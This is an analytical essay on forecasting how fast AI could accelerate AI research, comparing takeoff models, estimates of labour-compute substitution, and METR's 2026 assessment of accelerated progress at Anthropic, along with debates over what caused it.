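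If taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity, because it needs no extra chips or coding. It occurs in 38% of simulations with Lifland's settings. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, whereas in AI 2027's model each takes about 70% as long as the last.

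A small calculation shows why this ratio matters more than the initial speed. Suppose that the first doubling takes a month. If each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, ten doublings take 3.2 months in total. If each takes 20% longer, they take 26 months. Making the workers fast enough to halve the first doubling would halve both totals, but the second would still be eight times as long as the first. (The newer model's actual takeoffs are faster than this suggests, because companies also get more chips and better coding.)

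The AI Futures Project estimates a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as AI 2027's median. In the median simulation with Lifland's settings, going from the automated coder to superintelligence takes about five years. Lifland's own median is two years because he also considers factors outside the model. AI companies with vast amounts of labour could move to research that needs fewer chips, as Kokotajlo and Lifland also argued in reply to the objection from Amdahl's law. Chip design, chip production and the wider economy could also be automated.

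A simpler model supports the view that worker speed isn't the main uncertainty, at least before full automation. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) divides human labour by the share of the work that AI can't yet do. When AI can do 99% of the work, the human staff counts as 100 times larger. The speed of each AI doesn't enter the calculation. When METR varied one setting at a time, stronger diminishing returns to software research and a slower spread of automation across tasks delayed automation the most, while the other settings had modest effects.

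Evidence of acceleration can still change these forecasts a lot, even if the assumed speed of a worker stays the same. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the modelled chance of this happening by then had been below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings. When the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. They also tried keeping only simulations in which the speedup had been 1.2 in May, and the dates moved later because the speedup was growing less steeply.

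### Where speed enters Forethought's model

Davidson and Houlden's model for Forethought uses the speed of the AI workers only once, to estimate the initial speed-up, which is how much faster software improves when AIs first take over AI research. That estimate uses the workforce of thirty copies per researcher, each thirty times as fast. After that, the model assumes that cognitive labour grows in proportion to the quality of the software, without tracking the speed of a worker.

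The initial speed-up has a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32. Most of Forethought's estimation methods give more than 8. Researchers' direct answers imply 10, their answers about separate improvements imply 28, and a simple economic formula gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median to be conservative and noted that earlier, weaker AIs may already have made the easiest improvements.

The formula raises speed to the power of 0.5, which amounts to assuming that research would keep 32% of its pace with a tenth of the computing power. AI 2027's figure is 40%, so the formula is slightly more pessimistic. With thirty copies of each researcher, it gives an initial speed-up of 8.8 if the AIs are 10 times as fast as people, 15 if they are 30 times as fast and 28 if they are 100 times as fast. Only the 15 is Forethought's. The median of 8 is close to the formula's result for AIs that are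 10 times as fast.

Doubling the initial speed-up makes everything in the model happen twice as fast. But the results depend even more on a second setting, r, the number of times that software doubles when the total research put into it doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates, and if it is below 1, progress slows down. The time for each doubling is the time for the last one multiplied by:

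2^(p × (1/r − 1))

where p, with a median of 0.3, is the exponent for the effect of parallel labour on the pace of progress. Davidson and Houlden's median for r is 1.2. They began with 1.4, from data on how quickly computer vision programs became more efficient, and adjusted it several times. They raised it to about 4 because better software also makes AIs more capable, then lowered it for the lack of new chips and for returns that get worse over time.

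The next table shows how long a company would need to make three years' worth of AI progress through software alone. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months and supplied half of all progress, so three years' worth takes 24 software doublings. The times are new calculations that ignore the model's upper limit on how good software can get. Including that limit would make them longer.

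| Returns to research (r) | Initial speed-up of 2 | Initial speed-up of 8 | Initial speed-up of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 23 years | 5.6 years | 1.4 years |
| 1.2 | 2.1 years | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| 2.4 | 1 year | 3 months | 3.5 weeks |

A sixteenfold change in the initial speed-up (across each row) changes the time by a factor of sixteen, while a fourfold change in r (down each column) changes it by a factor of more than twenty. Most of the effect of r comes from its drop below 1, where each doubling takes longer than the last and the initial advantage soon runs out.

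When all its settings are treated as uncertain, Forethought's model gives about a 60% chance that software alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it will compress more than ten years into one. The model also gives roughly a 20% chance of an explosion faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median. Davidson and Houlden warn that they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

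Forethought counts any later gains in speed, like gains in ability, as extra copies. It cites Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold increase in effective compute might give a company 1,000 times as many copies, each four times as fast and much more capable. Copies that started at thirty times human speed would then run at 120 times human speed. The workforce would grow much less from the added speed than from the added copies.

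### Can labour replace computing power?

Forethought's model assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, is exactly 1. Davidson and Houlden call this an important assumption. Changing it can change the forecast more than any plausible error in the speed figure. The table below shows the gain from faster research labour when computing power stays fixed, in a hypothetical case where the two inputs start out equally important.

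| σ | 10 times faster | 30 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 10 | 30 |

The effect of the assumed speed on a forecast depends on σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power in research. If σ is 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, so faster workers add nothing without more chips. The assumed speed changes the forecast a great deal if σ is 2, because labour can then readily replace computing power.

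*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first empirical estimates of how easily labour can replace computing power at leading AI companies, but the two versions of its model give conflicting results. In the baseline version, the two are strong substitutes, so automated research could accelerate without running short of chips. The alternative version accounts for the growing amount of computing power needed for experiments close to the size of the largest models. In that version σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, is about 0, so more labour alone may not be enough for explosive progress.

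An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Economists can estimate σ from how companies change their mix of inputs when prices change. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to salaries, and companies respond by buying 100 times as much of it for each researcher. They appear to replace labour with computing power very readily, and σ comes out at 2. But suppose experiments on the largest models also come to need 100 times as much computing power. Each researcher then runs the same number of large experiments as before, although the price of each one has risen tenfold relative to salaries. Companies didn't cut back at all when the price rose, so σ comes out at 0.

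The disagreement is therefore mostly about what counts as an input. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, the right measure is total computing power and the baseline applies, but if they have to show that new methods work at full scale, the right measure is the number of large experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that their data were limited, especially on research compute and wages, and they hope to run randomised trials that measure σ more directly.

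Forethought is more optimistic. The number of large experiments hasn't grown much in recent years while software has kept improving, so Davidson and Houlden conclude that a fixed supply of chips would reduce the returns to research only modestly, and they lower their estimate of r from 4 to 3. But a σ of 0 could also produce steady progress with a steady number of large experiments. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would need to find out whether progress speeds up when a company adds labour without adding large experiments.

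*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) names other possible limits besides a shortage of chips for experiments, namely the computing power that runs the AI researchers, the computing power for training new models, and data. It also points out that human labour could remain a bottleneck if AI can help with only some parts of research. Faster AI workers would do little to relieve a shortage of training compute unless they found ways to train models with less of it.

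Whitfill and Wu's estimates also can't show whether faster researchers substitute for computing power better than more researchers do. Whitfill said in an online discussion that the model ignores differences in skill and speed between workers, and the data come only from people working at roughly human speed. AIs that could watch every experiment closely and redesign it while it ran might need fewer chips for the same result, so their σ could be higher than the one for people.

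## What measured acceleration at AI companies shows

By late 2026, forecasters could test their models and polls against evidence that AI progress had sped up at one company, Anthropic. But the evidence is about the pace of the whole company's progress, and a company can speed up without any especially fast AI worker.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it mostly used for data analysis. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up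 the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

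The result also depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Anthropic's acceleration therefore comes from people working with AI, while most of the forecasts describe AI researchers that have replaced people.

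Outsiders can't check the 80%. Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's own estimates have moved in the same direction. In April 2026 the company described the speedup from AI as well short of a doubling, and in August it reported publicly that the factor was still below 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report put the central estimate just under 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.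 All these estimates rely on Anthropic's data, so they are not independent checks on one another.

### From twice as fast to a forecast for 2027

Lifland and colleagues based their estimate of a 1.7-fold speedup from AI on METR's two main figures. If progress is 90% faster than before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it 72% faster, or about 1.7 times as fast.

This 1.7-fold speedup covers all AI progress, while AI 2027's progress multipliers cover only algorithms. If algorithms supply half of all progress, they would have to improve 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast (this conversion is not in the forecast). Lifland and colleagues calculate that Anthropic is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

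Before METR's report, Kokotajlo expected the superhuman AI researcher soonest of the group, and he gave only even odds of its arriving before 2029. The report was the biggest single reason for the group's move to 2027. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

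| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each benchmark point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
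| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The first method assumes that AI keeps improving at the past year's pace, with no further acceleration. Even so, AI reaches the milestone much earlier than it would have at the old pace. The last method gives an earlier date mainly because its simulations usually start with better research taste and let automation speed up later progress.

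Most of the methods draw on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. If the recent acceleration were smaller than METR estimates, several of the dates would move later together. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

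### Why doubling progress may take much faster researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra's estimate has three steps. First, algorithms supply only part of AI progress, so algorithmic progress has to speed up by more than a factor of 2 to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration. Second, research needs compute for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments keeps growing as before, research labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a company needs more and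 more labour to sustain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary increase is about tenfold.

The result of the second step depends on how much weight labour is given. Greenblatt's formula uses an exponent of 0.55 for labour instead of 0.5, which lowers the range from 4–9 to about 3.5–7.4. Cotra does not make this comparison.

Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 from internal models, close to Cotra's estimate of 10. But the steps behind that estimate are rough enough that much lower or higher reports would also fit it, and Cotra says a substantially higher or lower figure is plausible.

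Cotra describes the tenfold gain as a "time warp bubble", in which each researcher experiences ten days for every day that passes outside. She means this to be a bigger gain than giving each researcher a team of ten. Cotra argues that if AI progress keeps accelerating this way, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Cotra calculated how much labour would explain the acceleration and expressed it as a time warp, meaning an equivalent increase in speed. The calculation would give the same answer if Anthropic's AIs were no faster than people but extremely numerous.

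### More chips, or a larger model?

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR gives AI too much credit for the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in the compute researchers use for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips.

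Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a company increases both inputs by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportion attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to the extra chips. AI's contribution would then make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, by the same arithmetic that gives 1.7.

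The argument also weakens Cotra's estimate. To make software improve three times as fast with no extra chips, labour would have to rise 7.4-fold under this formula. If research compute rose threefold as well, a threefold increase in labour would be enough. (Neither Tadepalli nor Cotra makes this calculation, which leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find.)

Tadepalli infers the extra chips from what a sensible company would do, not from Anthropic's records. The weakest assumption is that a company can keep adding chips without paying more for each one. In practice, it would have to buy scarce hardware or take chips from training and customers. If each additional chip costs more than the last, the company adds fewer, and AI accounts for more of the acceleration. By Tadepalli's calculation, AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of an additional chip rises about 2.5-fold with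 each doubling of research compute.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as an effect of AI, since Anthropic might not have wanted the extra chips without AI. The answer matters for forecasts because, if much of the gain came from extra chips, progress can't keep accelerating in the same way unless research compute keeps growing too.

Another sceptic, the LessWrong user dprkay, redrew METR's graph (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) and found that the data also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Such a jump raises the average pace for the year but doesn't show that research will stay fast. If AI caused 80% of the lasting increase, the 1.7 would fall to 1.5 (this figure is not dprkay's).

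Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the public models alone could support the view that the jump is the only change, but argues that this view fails once Anthropic's internal models are included. Dprkay agrees that METR's assessment rules out a jump alone. The dispute is therefore about the size of the lasting acceleration. Even a speedup of 1.5 would exceed Greenblatt's forecast for the year, which Mowshowitz reports as 1.15 to 1.3.

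### How much faster individuals work

Studies of individual workers can compare how long the same kind of task takes with and without AI. Between February and June 2025, METR ran an experiment with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. It randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, and tasks with AI took 19% longer (95% interval 2% to 39%). The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

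METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study, and by an estimated 4% for the new recruits. The intervals around both estimates include zero effect.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The experiment was therefore missing the tasks on which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made working without AI even less attractive.

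Some developers also had trouble recording their time, because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Suppose an agent takes three hours to do a job that a person could do in two, but the person spends only ten minutes giving instructions and checking the result. The agent is slower than the person, but the person can do several such jobs in a day and so gets more done.

Anthropic's records of merged code, or code accepted into its software, have the same limitation, because one very fast agent and ten slow ones could produce the same amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. The METR note on researcher productivity converts this into a gain of about 2.8 per researcher, and then into research 1.77 times as fast overall. But AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first experiment,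 developers with AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Correcting for a middle value cuts the eightfold increase to 4.4 and the gain per researcher to about 2. Some of the extra code may also be barely useful.

In a March 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees typically reported that AI had increased their output fourfold, according to METR. The first developer experiment gives reason to treat such answers cautiously. METR (2026) had also reviewed a survey of model use in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

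Even honest, well-calibrated survey answers might not show how much AI speeds up work. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that it is of little use to ask how much faster work goes or what share of it AI does, because AI changes what work a company does. The commenter distinguishes serial from parallel labour acceleration. A survey could ask employees to compare having their AI tools with working several times as fast themselves, and with having several more colleagues.

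Spending on AI could give a rough idea of how many copies each researcher runs. Suppose a researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day. At $25 per million output tokens, Anthropic's standard price for Opus 5, that would buy 96 million tokens. One copy writing 60 tokens per second produces about 5 million in 24 hours, so the budget would cover about 18 copies writing all day. The tokens that agents read also cost money, but if only a quarter of the budget went to writing, it would still pay for four or five copies around the clock.

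### Different causes, same acceleration

Many combinations of speed and numbers could produce Cotra's tenfold increase in research labour. If the parallelisation exponent is 0.5, as in the AI Futures Model, all these workforces supply the same amount:

| Speed of each worker, relative to before | Number of workers, relative to before | Combined labour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 |
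| 2.5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 |

Better judgement or more computing power per idea would reduce the labour needed, which would lower all the figures in the table. None of the combinations requires workers thirty times as fast as people. The second row is roughly in line with the speeds of deployed models, although real agents don't yet match human researchers in every part of the job.

The few public remarks by Anthropic's staff suggest that the number of agents matters. One researcher told METR that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, and another described running many more experiments at once. A third said that code was no longer a bottleneck, and that only ideas and compute were. That could be because agents write code very quickly or because there are enough of them. Tadepalli uses these remarks to argue that chips are important.

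Later progress depends on what caused the acceleration. Consider two hypothetical companies whose software improves 2.4 times as fast as it would without AI. Before AI, coding took 60% of each research cycle at both companies, and experiments and other work took the rest. Company A's AIs code thirty times as fast as people but don't improve the choice of experiments. By Amdahl's law, its research goes 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6/30) ≈ 2.4 times as fast. Company B's AIs code only twice as fast as people, which makes research 1.43 times as fast, but they also choose better experiments, so each one yields 1.67 times as much useful knowledge. Multiplying these two gains also gives about 2.4.

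Now suppose that the next generation of AI codes thirty times as fast as people at both companies.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of software progress today | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Pace once coding is 30 times as fast | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Time for ten years of unaided progress at that pace | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| Time if each experiment also yields another 1.67 times as much | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |

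Company A has the faster AIs today but would have the slower takeoff, because it has already gained nearly all the benefit of fast coding, while Company B has most of it still to come. A forecaster who saw only the 2.4 figure could not tell which company was about to accelerate.

Anthropic could resemble either company. If its internal agents are no faster than the models it sells, it is ahead of AI 2027's schedule for progress without having reached the agent speeds in that scenario. Faster agents could then still accelerate its research a good deal. But its researchers may already use much faster versions, in which case the present acceleration includes some of the gain that forecasters expect later.

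Records that AI companies could collect, or may already have, would help to separate the causes:

| Cause of faster progress | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Faster work | Less clock time from an idea to working code, and a larger share of each research cycle spent waiting for experiments |
| More copies | More agents and more ideas under way on each project, with little change in the length of a cycle |
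| Better judgement | A larger share of experiments leading to improvements that the company keeps |
| More computing power | More chip time for each idea tested |

Since several of these changes probably happened together, records alone might not show how much each contributed. A company could learn more by randomly giving some research teams agents that run 2.5 times as fast, as in Anthropic's fast mode, while keeping the model, the number of agents and the chips for experiments the same for every team. If the teams with faster agents finished their research cycles only slightly sooner, raising the speed further would probably add little unless the company also changed how it ran its experiments.
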